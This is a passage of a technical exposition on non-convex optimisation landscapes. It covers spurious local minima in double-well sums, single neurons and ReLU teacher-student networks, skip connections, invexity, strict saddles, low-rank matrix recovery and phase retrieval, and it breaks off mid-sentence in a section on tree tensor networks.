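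The gradient of F is zero exactly when every coordinate is at one of the three critical points of f, so F has 3ⁿ critical points. The Hessian is diagonal, and its eigenvalues are the second derivatives of f at the coordinates. They are all positive when every coordinate is at the bottom of a well, which gives 2ⁿ strict minima. Every other critical point has at least one eigenvalue of −3.93 and is a strict saddle. The only global minimum has every coordinate at −1.036. Each coordinate in the worse well adds about 0.60 to the value of F.

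With n = 20 there are 1,048,576 strict minima and about 3.5 billion critical points. Under gradient flow, each coordinate moves independently. If a coordinate's starting point is uniform on [−2, 2], it starts to the left of the barrier at 0.075 with probability 2.075/4, or about 0.519. The run reaches the global minimum only if all twenty coordinates start to the left of the barrier, which happens about twice in a million runs.

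| Coordinates in the worse well | Number of minima | Value of F | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −6.11 | 0.0002% |
| 1 | 20 | −5.51 | 0.004% |
| 5 | 15,504 | −3.11 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 184,756 | −0.11 | 17.4% |
| 15 | 15,504 | 2.89 | 1.0% |
| 20 | 1 | 5.88 | 0.00004% |

A typical run gets about half the coordinates right, but restarting from a new random point discards that progress. With so many minima, independent restarts of gradient descent are therefore a poor way to solve this problem. If we know that F is a sum, however, we can minimise over each coordinate separately by trying both wells, which takes only 40 runs in one variable. So a large number of minima does not by itself make a problem hard.

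### When the second well disappears

The right-hand well disappears when c reaches 8/(3√3), about 1.54, because the critical points solve 4x³ − 4x = −c and 4x³ − 4x has a local minimum of −8/(3√3) at x = 1/√3. As c rises to this threshold, the right-hand minimum and the barrier move towards each other and merge at x = 1/√3, where the slope and curvature are both zero but the function has no minimum. For negative c, the left-hand well disappears in the same way.

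| c | Barrier at x | Depth of the worse well below the barrier | Height of the worse minimum above the global one | Runs per million that reach the global minimum, n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.270 | 0.20 | 1.98 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.004 | 2.93 | 83 |
| 1.6 | none | none | none | 1,000,000 |

As the tilt grows, the worse minimum gets worse, but gradient flow from any point to the right of the barrier still ends there, even when the well is only 0.004 deep. Just below the threshold tilt, about 150 runs in a million reach the better minimum, and just above it they all do. Finite steps or a little noise could carry a run out of such a shallow well at a much smaller tilt.

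### Exponentially many minima for one neuron

The number of local minima can grow in the same way even in a learning problem with a single neuron. A neuron with inputs x and weights w outputs φ(w·x), where φ is a fixed function. In *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, Auer, Herbster and Warmuth (1996) studied the logistic function φ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1, and measured error as the sum of squared differences between actual and desired outputs. They proved that n training examples with d inputs each can produce ⌊n/d⌋^d local minima, where ⌊n/d⌋ is n/d rounded down.

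The construction begins with a neuron that has a single input x and weight w. The logistic function is almost constant when wx is far from zero, so an example with a large x produces a narrow dip in the error close to w = 0 and adds nearly a constant elsewhere. An example with a smaller x produces a wider dip further out. If each new example has a large enough x, it adds a dip without destroying the earlier ones, so n examples can give n minima.

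Auer and colleagues illustrate this with two examples, x = 10 with desired output 0.55 and x = 0.7 with desired output 0.25. The error has a strict minimum of about 0.064 at w = 0.013 and another of about 0.30 at w = −1.57. At the worse minimum the neuron fits the second example, but its output on the first is almost 0 instead of 0.55. Small changes in w barely affect that output, so they cannot reduce the error.

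We can extend this from one input to d by giving each input its own copy of these examples, with all the other inputs set to zero. The error is then a sum of functions of one weight each, like the sum of double wells, so twenty inputs and forty examples give 2²⁰ minima.

The general proof encloses each minimum in a box where some interior point has lower error than every boundary point. Such a box must contain a local minimum, but the argument does not show that the minimum is strict. It is strict for this construction with the logistic function, because the error is a sum of non-constant analytic functions, each depending on a single weight.

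These minima can occur only when no weight vector fits all the examples. If some w₀ fits every example exactly, moving in a straight line from any other w towards w₀ brings each output closer to its target or leaves it unchanged. The error therefore falls to zero along this line, so there are no spurious minima.

Changing the loss also removes the extra local minima. With the log loss used in logistic regression, training the same neuron is a convex problem, and its only minimum on the two examples above is again near w = 0.013. For every differentiable increasing φ, Auer and colleagues construct a "matching loss" that makes the training problem convex.

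*On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks* (2015) adapts the construction to the ReLU function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which is the usual choice in modern networks. A small case has one weight and two examples, x = 1 with target 2 and x = −1 with target 1. The error is

(ReLU(w) − 2)² + (ReLU(−w) − 1)².

The loss on this pair of examples has a strict local minimum of 1 at w = 2 and another of 4 at w = −1. If a random start is equally likely to be positive or negative, gradient flow finds the lower minimum half the time. With d weights, each started independently and with its own such pair of examples, it finds the best combination with probability 2^(−d).

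Extra neurons undo this particular construction. Two ReLU neurons with weights 2 and −1 fit both examples, since each handles one sign of the input. The paper divides the parameter space into regions within which no neuron switches on or off for any example and no output weight changes sign. For examples with one non-zero input each, a random start of a network with n neurons lies in a region that contains a best possible fit with probability at least

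1 − 2d(3/4)ⁿ.

With 100 inputs, 40 neurons are enough for 99.8%. This bound applies only to the region where a run starts, which gradient descent could still leave.

### Spurious minima when an exact fit exists

A single logistic neuron has no spurious minima if it can fit the data exactly, but a network can have them even then. For example, two ReLU units can exactly fit the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with desired outputs 1, 0 and 1, because ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|. If each unit has a bias (a constant added to its input) large enough to keep it active on all three examples, the network computes a straight line on these data, and so does every network with nearby parameters. The best straight line is the constant 2/3, with a mean squared error of 2/9, so parameters that produce it in this way are a spurious local minimum. The minimum isn't strict, because many nearby parameters produce the same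 line.

Christof (2020), in *On the Stability Properties and the Optimization Landscape of Training Problems*, notes that most known constructions of spurious minima rely on this ability of a network to imitate a linear model. Christof extends the idea to deep networks whose activation function is straight on some interval, as ReLU is. Under mild conditions, such a network has spurious minima for an open set of label vectors, so a small enough change to the labels does not remove them. The error at these minima can also be arbitrarily far above the lowest achievable error.

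A ridge penalty gave the convex problem with two identical features a unique solution, but Christof proves that penalising the size of a network's parameters does not, in general, remove its spurious minima. The theorems establish that these minima are local and that the error grows as the network's outputs move away from those at the minimum, but not that the minima are strict in the parameters or how often training reaches them.

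### Students that imitate a teacher

To find out how often training gets stuck, researchers use problems whose global minimum they know. They fix one network, the teacher, and train a second, the student, to reproduce its outputs. If the student has at least as many hidden units as the teacher, the global minimum of the loss is zero, so any local minimum with a positive loss is spurious.

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied students of the form

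ReLU(w₁·x) + … + ReLU(w_K·x),

with inputs x drawn from a standard normal distribution and the squared error averaged over that whole distribution. The teacher has the same form, and its weight vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. This looks like an easy case, with unlimited data, no noise and no overlap between the teacher's vectors. They nevertheless proved, with the help of a computer, that spurious local minima exist when teacher and student both have between 6 and 20 units. In high dimensions, nearly all teachers of these sizes lead to such minima, whether or not their vectors are exactly perpendicular.

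Their proof starts from a point where gradient descent has come to rest. The computer bounds the length ε of the gradient there, the smallest eigenvalue λ of the Hessian and the size B of the third-order terms. At distance τ from the point, the loss is higher by at least

τ(λτ/2 − Bτ²/6 − ε).

If this is positive for some τ, the loss is higher everywhere on the sphere of radius τ than at its centre, so there is a local minimum inside. This step does not prove that the minimum is strict. In experiments, Safran and Shamir found that gradient descent often reached spurious minima, and did so more often as the network grew. It reached them much less often when the student had a few more units than the teacher.

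### How a reversed unit stays reversed

Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, explain what these minima look like. They use the same set-up, with M teacher units and K student units. For weight vectors u and v at an angle θ, the average product of the two units' outputs is

‖u‖‖v‖(sin θ + (π − θ)cos θ)/(2π).

The loss is a sum of such terms over pairs of units, so it depends only on the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them, however many inputs there are. The equations of gradient flow can also be written in terms of these quantities. Huang and colleagues solved these equations numerically from 10,000 random starts for each pair of widths.

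The final losses cluster at a few separate levels. At each level above zero, some number k of student units point roughly opposite to the teacher vectors they should match. If we assume that the k reversed units all behave alike, and that the remaining units also behave like one another, the conditions for a critical point reduce to eleven equations when K = M. The losses calculated from these equations agree closely with the levels in the simulations.

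The identity ReLU(z) = |z|/2 + z/2 shows why a unit can get stuck pointing in the wrong direction. Reversing a unit changes z to −z, which leaves |z|/2 unchanged but flips the sign of z/2, so the reversed unit's error is exactly the linear function z. The other units can supply most of this missing function if each tilts slightly towards the neglected teacher vector.

With one reversed unit, about half of the other M − 1 units are active on any input, so to first order the best tilt adds 2/M times the neglected vector to each of them. This lowers the loss from 1/2 to about 1/(2M), or 0.03 with 17 units. Once the others have compensated, a small change to the reversed unit would do little to lower the loss further. Shrinking it or turning it sideways would lose the correct half, |z|/2, before the unit could lower the loss by pointing in the right direction. Huang and colleagues describe the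 same compensation in their simulations and find that it becomes unstable when too many units are reversed.

Experiments with other networks support this explanation. Leaky ReLU units, which have a small slope instead of zero for negative inputs, also end up reversed. Huang and colleagues saw no reversed units in a few runs with an S-shaped activation function, which satisfies φ(−z) = −φ(z), so no part of a reversed unit's output would be right. When they forced the student's vectors to stay perpendicular and of fixed length, the other units could not compensate for a reversed one, and the separate loss levels disappeared. However, the constraint did not help training. With 17 units, all the constrained runs ended at high losses without recovering the teacher.

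The chance of success falls quickly as the networks grow:

| Teacher units M | Runs reaching the global minimum, K = M | Runs reaching it, K = M + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 86.1% | 99.7% |
| 11 | 55.9% | 94.3% |
| 14 | 28.1% | 81.2% |
| 17 | 13.2% | 57.5% |
| 19 | 7.4% | 44.2% |

With 20 teacher and 20 student units, 5.2% of runs succeed, far more than the 0.0002% for double wells with 20 coordinates. If the units succeeded or failed independently, each would succeed 86% of the time, compared with 99.8% in networks of 6 units. The estimate of 1/(2M) suggests that this rate declines because a larger network can compensate for a reversed unit more easily.

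### Which minima survive extra units

For a teacher with 17 units, Huang and colleagues also sorted the final states by the number of reversed units:

| Reversed units | Student width 17 | Student width 18 | Student width 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

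The columns do not add up to 100% because some runs ended with more than four reversed units or did not settle. The figure for width 19 is less certain than it looks. In a separate comparison of training methods, the same paper lists 77.50% for plain gradient descent at that width, and 99.48% when the student's output weights are trained too.

Adding one unit eliminates the family with a single reversed unit. Huang and colleagues found no stable solution of its equations at width 18, and none of the 10,000 runs ended in that family. Families with two or more reversed units persist, and the share of runs that end with four reversed units rises slightly.

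The minima that remain at width 18 have a different arrangement from the 17-unit ones, in which the extra unit takes part in the compensation rather than being idle. Huang and colleagues tested 17-unit minima with and without an idle unit added, by perturbing the weights at random and letting gradient descent continue. Without the added unit, the network returned to within about 0.001 of where it had been, but with it the network moved away. This agrees with a 2021 proof by Safran, Yehudai and Shamir that, under certain conditions, splitting a unit in two turns a spurious minimum into a saddle.

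The network returned to almost the same weights at width 17, which suggests that those minima are strict, because on a flat set it could have settled at a neighbouring point. This evidence is numerical, and Huang and colleagues do not prove strictness for any of the families.

### Spurious minima at every width

Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, prove that making the student wide enough does not always remove every spurious minimum, despite the sharp improvement from 17 to 19 units. Much of the proof came from AI tools, and the proof assistant Lean has checked it. Their teacher has two inputs and three units, with weight vectors of length 1 at angles of 0°, 150° and 240°. The student's output weights are now trained as well, so each unit has a direction and a size, which is its output weight times the length of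 its weight vector.

For a student with three units, they prove that there is a strict spurious minimum extremely close to these values:

| Student unit | Size | Direction | Nearest exact opposite of a teacher unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 319.9° | 330° |
| 2 | 1.391 | 190.1° | 180° |
| 3 | 0.604 | 65.4° | 60° |

The proof uses strong convexity locally. In a small box around these values, every eigenvalue of the Hessian of a rescaled loss is at least 1/16, and the gradient at the centre is shorter than 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The earlier bound for strongly convex functions then implies that a strict minimum lies within about 5 × 10⁻⁹ of the centre, well inside the box. Its loss cannot be zero, because the teacher's output has a kink along a line where the student's is smooth.

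All three student units are almost reversed. If they were exactly reversed and had size 1, the student's error would be a linear function, the dot product of the input with the sum of the teacher's vectors. The student corrects nearly all of this error by turning its units by 5 to 10 degrees and changing their sizes. The formula for pairs of units gives a loss of about 0.004 at this minimum, compared with 0.97 for a network that always outputs zero, so a spurious minimum can be quite good.

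To extend the result to wider students, Zimmermann and colleagues split the third unit into several units with the same direction, whose sizes add up to 0.604. The split leaves the network's outputs unchanged, and turning the parts in slightly different directions cannot lower the loss. At the third unit's direction, adding a little weight changes the loss at a rate of zero, and this rate curves upwards as the direction turns either way. Spreading the parts out is therefore never better than putting a single unit at their average direction, which cannot lower the loss either because the three-unit network is already at a minimum.

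So a spurious minimum exists at every width of three or more, but it is strict only at width three. In a wider student, shifting some magnitude from one part of the split unit to another does not change the loss, so the minimum belongs to a flat set. The theorem does not give the size of the minimum's basin, and a wide student may rarely reach it from a random start. The theorem is therefore compatible with the high success rates that Huang and colleagues found for a different teacher.

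### Removing them with a linear skip connection

Reversing a unit causes a purely linear error, so a network that can produce any linear function directly has no need for compensation. A linear skip connection does this by adding a term b·x, with b trained along with the other parameters:

b·x + s₁ReLU(w₁·x) + … + s_nReLU(w_n·x).

In the three-unit example, an exact fit now lies close to the old spurious minimum. In this fit, each student unit points exactly opposite its teacher unit, every size is 1, and b is the sum of the teacher's vectors.

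Zimmermann and colleagues prove that every local minimum of the loss has zero loss under these conditions:

- The inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and the loss is the average over that whole distribution.
- The teacher's output weights are positive, and its weight vectors lie in a plane, though the inputs may have any number of dimensions.
- The student has a trained skip connection and at least as many hidden units as the teacher.
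- The student's output weights at the minimum are not negative.

The loss splits into two parts because |z| and z are uncorrelated for normally distributed inputs. One part is ½‖b − b*‖², where b* is the best skip vector for the current hidden units, and this part is zero at every local minimum. The other part is the loss of a network with |z|/2 in place of ReLU(z). Since |z|/2 has the same value for z and −z, reversing the direction of a unit's vector does not change this part.

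The rest of the proof rules out spurious minima of this second part. At such a minimum, the lines of the student and teacher units would have to alternate one by one around the circle, which is impossible if the student has more units than the teacher. If both have the same number of units, Zimmermann and colleagues construct a direction in which the loss has negative curvature, so the point is not a minimum.

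The theorem does not cover the 17-unit teacher that Huang and colleagues studied, because 17 perpendicular vectors cannot all lie in a plane. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the restriction to a plane is unnecessary, but their argument depends on the order of lines around a circle, which has no obvious counterpart in higher dimensions. For a finite sample of inputs close enough to the normal distribution, they can rule out only spurious minima that are the lowest point within a radius fixed in advance. They do not prove that gradient descent converges to an exact fit, and the effect of skip connections on the minima of deeper networks remains open.

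## Non-convex problems whose local minima are all solutions

The student network with a skip connection has a non-convex loss, but under the stated conditions all its local minima are global. In a smooth convex problem without constraints, every critical point is a global minimum, and a strict minimum is the only minimum. Every critical point is also a global minimum for some non-convex objectives. Benign landscapes satisfy a weaker condition, in which every local minimum is global and every other critical point is a strict saddle. In both of these non-convex cases, a strict minimum may not be the only minimum.

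### Invex functions

A differentiable function f is invex if there is some vector-valued function η for which

f(v) ≥ f(w) + ∇f(w)·η(v, w)

for all v and w. Convex functions satisfy this with η(v, w) = v − w, which gives the tangent inequality. As in the convex case, it follows that every critical point is a global minimum.

The converse also holds. If every critical point is a global minimum, we can set η(v, w) to zero wherever ∇f(w) is zero, and elsewhere to

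(f(v) − f(w))∇f(w)/‖∇f(w)‖².

*Revisiting Invex Functions* (2025) extends this construction to functions with kinks. Since the construction works for any such function, invexity is just a restatement of the property we want and is no easier to check.

The function x² + 3 sin²x is invex because its derivative, 2x + 3 sin 2x, is zero only at the global minimum x = 0. It is not convex because its second derivative at x = π/2 is −4.

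An invex function may not have a minimum. *KKT conditions for optimization with generalized invex fuzzy functions* (2026) gives the example x³ + x. Its derivative, 3x² + 1, is never zero, so the function has no critical points and is therefore invex, but it decreases without bound as x goes to −∞.

An invex function can also have two strict minima. Take

(x²y − x − 1)² + (x² − 1)².

Both squares are zero at (1, 2) and (−1, 0) and nowhere else, so these are strict global minima. The derivative with respect to y is 2x²(x²y − x − 1). If it is zero because x = 0, the derivative with respect to x is 2, so the point is not critical. Otherwise the first square is zero, and the derivative with respect to x is 4x(x² − 1), which leaves only the two minima. There is no saddle between them because y goes to infinity along the lowest route from one to the other as x approaches 0.

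Invexity says nothing about speed. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition does, by requiring that for some μ > 0

‖∇f(w)‖² ≥ 2μ(f(w) − f(w*))

at every point w, where w* is a global minimum. This is Łojasiewicz's inequality with exponent ½, but holding everywhere instead of only near one point. It is also the only consequence of strong convexity that the proof of fast convergence for gradient descent used. As Ma (2021), in *Why Do Local Methods Solve Nonconvex Problems?*, notes, the error therefore shrinks geometrically under this condition too, with small enough steps.

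### The strict-saddle property

Many non-convex objectives have saddles, so they are not invex. To guarantee fast progress on them, we need saddles to be unstable by a definite amount. Ge, Jin and Zheng (2017), in *No Spurious Local Minima in Nonconvex Low Rank Problems*, call a function (θ, γ, ζ)-strict saddle if every point satisfies at least one of these conditions:

- The gradient has length at least θ.
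- The Hessian has an eigenvalue of −γ or less.
- There is a local minimum within distance ζ.

The untilted double well (x² − 1)² has this property with θ = 1, γ = 1 and ζ = 0.17. Its second derivative is at most −1 between −0.5 and 0.5. Everywhere else, either the slope has magnitude at least 1 or x is within 0.17 of one of the minima at ±1.

The property lets methods such as perturbed gradient descent find a point near a local minimum in polynomial time. That minimum may still be poor, since the sum of twenty tilted double wells has the property and also has poor local minima.

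If all local minima are also global, the same methods find a solution. Ma stresses that both conditions matter, because we cannot optimise some functions efficiently even though all their local minima are global.

### A factorisation with five critical points

Suppose we want to approximate a symmetric matrix M by a matrix of the form xxᵀ, whose entries are the products xᵢxⱼ. A natural objective is

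f(x) = ¼‖xxᵀ − M‖²,

where the squared norm of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries. For M = diag(3, 1), the matrix with 3 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, this is

f(x) = ¼[(x₁² − 3)² + 2x₁²x₂² + (x₂² − 1)²].

The gradient is ‖x‖²x − Mx, with components

x₁(‖x‖² − 3) and x₂(‖x‖² − 1).

If both coordinates were non-zero at a critical point, ‖x‖² would have to equal both 3 and 1. So at least one coordinate is zero, which leaves five critical points. The Hessian is 2xxᵀ + ‖x‖²I − M, where I is the identity matrix.

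| Critical point | Value | Hessian | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2.5 | diag(−3, −1) | strict local maximum |
| (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 2.25 | diag(−2, 2) | strict saddles |
| (√3, 0) and (−√3, 0) | 0.25 | diag(6, 2) | strict global minima |

The function is not convex, because the maximum lies halfway between the two minima. The minima differ only in sign and give the same approximation, diag(3, 0).

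Gradient flow converges to one of these minima from almost every starting point. x₁ grows at relative rate 3 − ‖x‖² and x₂ at relative rate 1 − ‖x‖², so the ratio x₂/x₁ shrinks like e^(−2t). Starting points with x₁ > 0 lead to (√3, 0), those with x₁ < 0 lead to (−√3, 0), and only those on the line x₁ = 0 lead elsewhere.

Ma proves the general case for any M with no negative eigenvalues. The critical points are zero and the eigenvectors of M, scaled so that ‖x‖² equals the eigenvalue λ. If λ is less than the largest eigenvalue λ₁, the curvature at x along the top eigenvector is λ − λ₁, which is negative. So only top eigenvectors can be local minima, and they are all global minima.

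The minima are strict only if the largest eigenvalue is not repeated. With M = I in two dimensions, the objective becomes ¼(‖x‖² − 1)² + ¼, and its minima are the points of the unit circle.

### Factors that can be rotated

One column can capture only one eigenvector. To capture more, we replace x by a matrix X with r columns and minimise ¼‖XXᵀ − M‖². If G is an r × r rotation or reflection, then GGᵀ = I and

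(XG)(XG)ᵀ = XXᵀ.

With one column, G can only be 1 or −1, which is why there were two minima above. With two or more columns, we can rotate X continuously without changing the objective.

For M = diag(3, 1) and two columns, the global minima are the matrices diag(√3, 1)G, where G is a rotation or a reflection, and the objective is zero at each of them. They form two closed curves in the four-dimensional space of X, one for rotations and one for reflections. At each minimum the Hessian has eigenvalues 6, 4, 2 and 0, and the zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction tangent to the curve. Every local minimum is global, but each lies on a curve of minima, so none is strict. More generally, when the r columns of X are linearly independent at a minimum, that minimum lies on a set of minima of dimension r(r − 1)/2, which is 45 for ten columns.

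The extra column also turns the minimum of the one-column problem into a strict saddle. If the first column is (√3, 0) and the second is (0, s), the objective is ¼(s² − 1)², whose curvature at s = 0 is −1.

We can recover a single answer by looking at the product P = XXᵀ instead of X. Mohammadi, Tinati and colleagues (2024), in *Stability properties of gradient flow dynamics for the symmetric low-rank matrix factorization*, show that under gradient flow P obeys

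dP/dt = (M − P)P + P(M − P).

For M = diag(3, 1) this system has four equilibria: 0, diag(3, 0), diag(0, 1) and diag(3, 1). The last is isolated and asymptotically stable, and the other three are unstable. The flat directions of the objective therefore affect only how we write the answer.

Using more columns than M has positive eigenvalues can slow the flow. For M = diag(3, 0) and the same two columns as before, the objective is ¼s⁴, and from s = 1 the error s² shrinks only as 1/(1 + 2t). Mohammadi and colleagues prove that the error from excess columns always shrinks at least as fast as 1/t. With exactly as many columns as positive eigenvalues, convergence is exponential from almost every starting point.

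### Recovering a matrix from measurements

So far we have known all of M. In matrix sensing, we know only m weighted sums of the entries of a d₁ × d₂ matrix M*, and that its rank r is low. We look for factors U and V, with r columns each, whose product UVᵀ reproduces these measurements. The objective is the average squared error plus a term ⅛‖UᵀU − VᵀV‖² that keeps the factors balanced. Without this term, the objective would have flat directions even with one column, since doubling U and halving V leaves UVᵀ unchanged.

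The main assumption is the restricted isometry property. It holds with constant δ for rank k if, for every matrix E of rank at most k, the average squared measurement of E lies between (1 − δ)‖E‖² and (1 + δ)‖E‖². *How Much Restricted Isometry is Needed In Nonconvex Matrix Recovery?* (2018) explains that the property should help because the fully observed problem has no spurious minima and the measurements approximately preserve its objective.

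In 2016 several groups proved results of this kind for individual problems, and Ge and colleagues unified them in 2017. They assume the measurements are noiseless and the property holds for rank 2r with δ = 1/20. Every local minimum then satisfies UVᵀ = M*, and the strict-saddle property holds. Measurements with independent normal weights meet the rank-2r assumption with high probability once m exceeds a constant times r(d₁ + d₂), which is about the number of free parameters in M*.

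Matrix completion is harder. Here we see each entry of M* with probability p, as when a film service knows only some of its users' ratings. The restricted isometry property fails, because a matrix with a single non-zero entry usually looks like zero. Ge and colleagues therefore assume that M* is incoherent, meaning that no row or column carries too much of it, and add a penalty on long rows of U and V. They also require p to be at least a constant times

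μ⁴r⁶κ⁶ log d / min(d₁, d₂),

where μ measures incoherence, κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero singular value of M*, and d is the larger of d₁ and d₂. With high probability, every local minimum then recovers M* exactly. The bound is demanding. For a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix with r = κ = 2, μ = 1 and a constant of 1, it exceeds 1, so the theorem would say nothing even if we saw every entry. Ge and colleagues also prove a similar result for robust principal component analysis, where a small share of the entries is corrupted.

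### When extra columns create a spurious minimum

Zhang and Sojoudi (2019), in *Sharp Restricted Isometry Bounds for the Inexistence of Spurious Local Minima*, later proved that the constant 1/20 can be relaxed to ½ for a matrix of rank one, where δ < ½ is both sufficient and necessary as a general guarantee.

In practice we rarely know the rank r* of M* and may choose a larger number of columns r. McRae and Zhang (2026), in *Sharp recovery and landscape guarantees for the nonconvex matrix LASSO*, prove that without noise or a penalty every second-order point recovers M* if the isometry property holds for rank r + r* with

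δ < 1/(1 + √(r*/r)).

They also show that this threshold is sharp and that no balancing term is needed. The threshold rises with r, but adding columns may not help, because the property must then also hold for matrices of higher rank, for which δ may be larger.

McRae and Zhang construct measurements for which this second effect wins. The measurements preserve the size of every matrix except that they shrink its component along one particular matrix G. Half of the squared norm of G lies along M*, and the other half is spread evenly over several unrelated directions. Here are the numbers for a rank-one M* and four unrelated directions, when the measured squared size of G is a sixth of its true value:

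| Columns r | δ for rank r + 1 | Threshold | Spurious minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.352 | 0.500 | no |
| 2 | 0.455 | 0.586 | no |
| 3 | 0.574 | 0.634 | no |
| 4 | 0.714 | 0.667 | yes |
| 7 | 0.714 | 0.726 | no |

With four columns, the factors can use all four unrelated directions at once, and their combined measurements approximate those of M* closely enough to create a local minimum at which UVᵀ has no overlap with M*. With fewer columns, the factors cannot use enough of the directions to do this. For five or six columns, δ is above the threshold, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

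Random measurements can behave similarly. McRae and Zhang tried to recover 50 × 51 matrices of rank two from 475 measurements with normally distributed weights. Local optimisation succeeded with two columns, sometimes ended at spurious minima with slightly more, and succeeded again with many more.

The factored problem also has a weaker guarantee than its convex counterpart, which optimises over the whole matrix and penalises the sum of its singular values. Convex methods can recover M* whenever δ for rank 2r* is below 1/√2, or about 0.707. Between 0.5 and 0.707, the factored problem with r = r* may have a spurious minimum. Its advantage is that it has r(d₁ + d₂) variables instead of d₁d₂. *Sharp Restricted Isometry Thresholds for Global Minima of Rank-Restricted Matrix LASSO* (2026) reports a widespread belief that spurious second-order points exist in practice but that local optimisation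 reaches a global minimum anyway, though nobody has proved this in general.

*Low-rank matrix recovery landscapes beyond RIP with application to rank-one measurements* (McRae, 2026) replaces the isometry property with a weaker condition, in which the upper bound only has to hold for matrices tangent to the set of low-rank matrices at M*. The weaker condition covers measurements of the form aᵀM*b with random vectors a and b, for which the usual property would require far too many measurements. The number needed is within a logarithmic factor of optimal when r is close to r*. The theorem does not cover matrix completion, because the lower bound fails for matrices that are not incoherent.

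### From the expected loss to a finite sample

In learning problems, theorists often study the expected loss, which averages over the whole distribution of examples, whereas a program minimises the average over a finite sample. For smooth losses, the minima and saddles of the two functions usually match once the sample is large enough. At a non-degenerate critical point of the expected loss, a small sampling error in the gradient moves the point slightly, and a small one in the Hessian leaves the signs of its eigenvalues unchanged, so minima and strict saddles keep their type.

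*The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses* (2016) proves that the gradients and Hessians of the empirical risk converge uniformly to those of the population risk once there are more examples than parameters, up to a logarithmic factor. In several problems, including robust regression and a form of non-convex classification, the critical points of the two risks therefore correspond one to one.

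Ma works through the example of a single neuron with increasing activation function φ. Suppose that each label is φ(w*·x) plus noise with mean zero. The gradient of the expected squared error L, with a factor of ½, satisfies

∇L(w)·(w − w*) = E[(φ(w·x) − φ(w*·x)) φ′(w·x) (w·x − w*·x)],

where E denotes the average over examples. Since φ is increasing, the first and last factors always have the same sign, so the right side is positive unless w and w* give the same predictions. If the features span the whole space, w* is the only critical point. With n examples and d parameters, all critical points in a bounded region lie within a distance of order √(d log n / n) of w*, with high probability.

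This is consistent with the exponentially many minima that Auer and colleagues constructed for such a neuron, because no single weight vector matches their labels, even on average.

### How a kink turns a saddle into a minimum

The argument for smooth losses requires the Hessian to converge, and with kinks it may not. Wang, Díaz and Jiang (2026), in *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization*, demonstrate the failure on phase retrieval. The task is to recover a vector x*, up to sign, from the squares (aᵢ·x*)², where the aᵢ are random vectors with independent standard normal entries. The robust version minimises

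F_n(x) = (1/n) Σ |(aᵢ·x)² − (aᵢ·x*)²|.

Every local minimum of the expected loss is a global minimum. If x* has length 1, these minima are x* and −x*, and both are sharp. The origin is a strict maximum. The remaining critical points form a sphere of radius about 0.44 in the subspace perpendicular to x*. They are all strict saddles, with curvature of about −1.57 along x*.

For a finite sample, Wang and colleagues prove that spurious sharp minima persist however large the sample. In any fixed dimension d ≥ 4, the limiting probability that F_n has at least one is above 0.136. They explain the mechanism with a function of one variable,

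−t² + a|t|,

where a is the average of n independent standard normal numbers. The average of a|t| is zero, so the expected function is −t², which has a strict maximum at 0. But a is positive with probability ½ for every n. Whenever it is, a|t| outweighs t² near 0, and the maximum becomes a sharp minimum.

The well around this minimum extends a distance a/2 on either side and has depth a²/4. With n = 10,000, a typical value of a is 0.01, so the well extends 0.005 each way and is 0.000025 deep. More data make the well smaller but no less likely to exist. Adding a smooth error a·t instead of a|t| moves the maximum to a/2 but does not turn it into a minimum.

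In phase retrieval, a spurious sharp minimum occurs where d of the n kinks meet at one point and are together strong enough to offset the slope of the other terms. There are about n^d ways to choose the kinks. The chance that they meet within about 1/√n of the sphere of saddles is of order 1/n, and the chance that they are then strong enough is of order n^(−d/2). The expected number of such minima is therefore of order n^(d/2−1). This average could come from rare samples with very many minima, so Wang and colleagues also bound the average of the squared count to get the figure of 0.136.

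In their experiments with d = 4 and 12 to 64 measurements, more than half of the random problems had a spurious sharp minimum. Yet these minima seem to do little harm. When they started a subgradient method with added noise near the sphere of saddles, with d = 100, its success rate rose sharply at about four measurements per dimension. The one-variable model suggests a reason, since its wells are so small that noise or a single step can carry a run out of them. The theorem therefore undermines the usual explanation for why such methods succeed on this problem, which is that the landscape is benign. The theorem covers only real, noiseless, normally distributed measurements in a fixed dimension. Wang and colleagues cite a result that a smoothed version of F_n has a benign landscape.

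### Tree tensor networks and parity

An objective can also have no spurious minima and still be slow to minimise. Consider

½(w₁w₂⋯w_k − 1)².

At any critical point that is not a global minimum, at least two of the weights are zero. We can move these slightly so that the product becomes positive, which lowers the objective. Every local minimum is therefore global. For k ≥ 3, however, the Hessian at the origin is zero, so the origin is a degenerate saddle. If all the weights start equal, gradient flow takes this long to bring them to 0.5:

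| Number of weights k | Time from 0.1 | Time from 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 98 |
| 4 | 48 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10⁷ | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |

With two weights the saddle is strict, so the delay grows only logarithmically as the starting point gets closer to it. If there are ten weights, starting ten times closer makes the delay a hundred million times as long.

In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) find a similar effect in tree tensor networks, a much richer family of models. These networks pass vectors up a tree. Each node combines the vectors from its children using a trainable map that is linear in each vector separately, as multiplication is linear in each factor. If the tree is a chain, the network is a product of matrices. If the tree has branches, the network can compute any logical formula that uses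 each input once.

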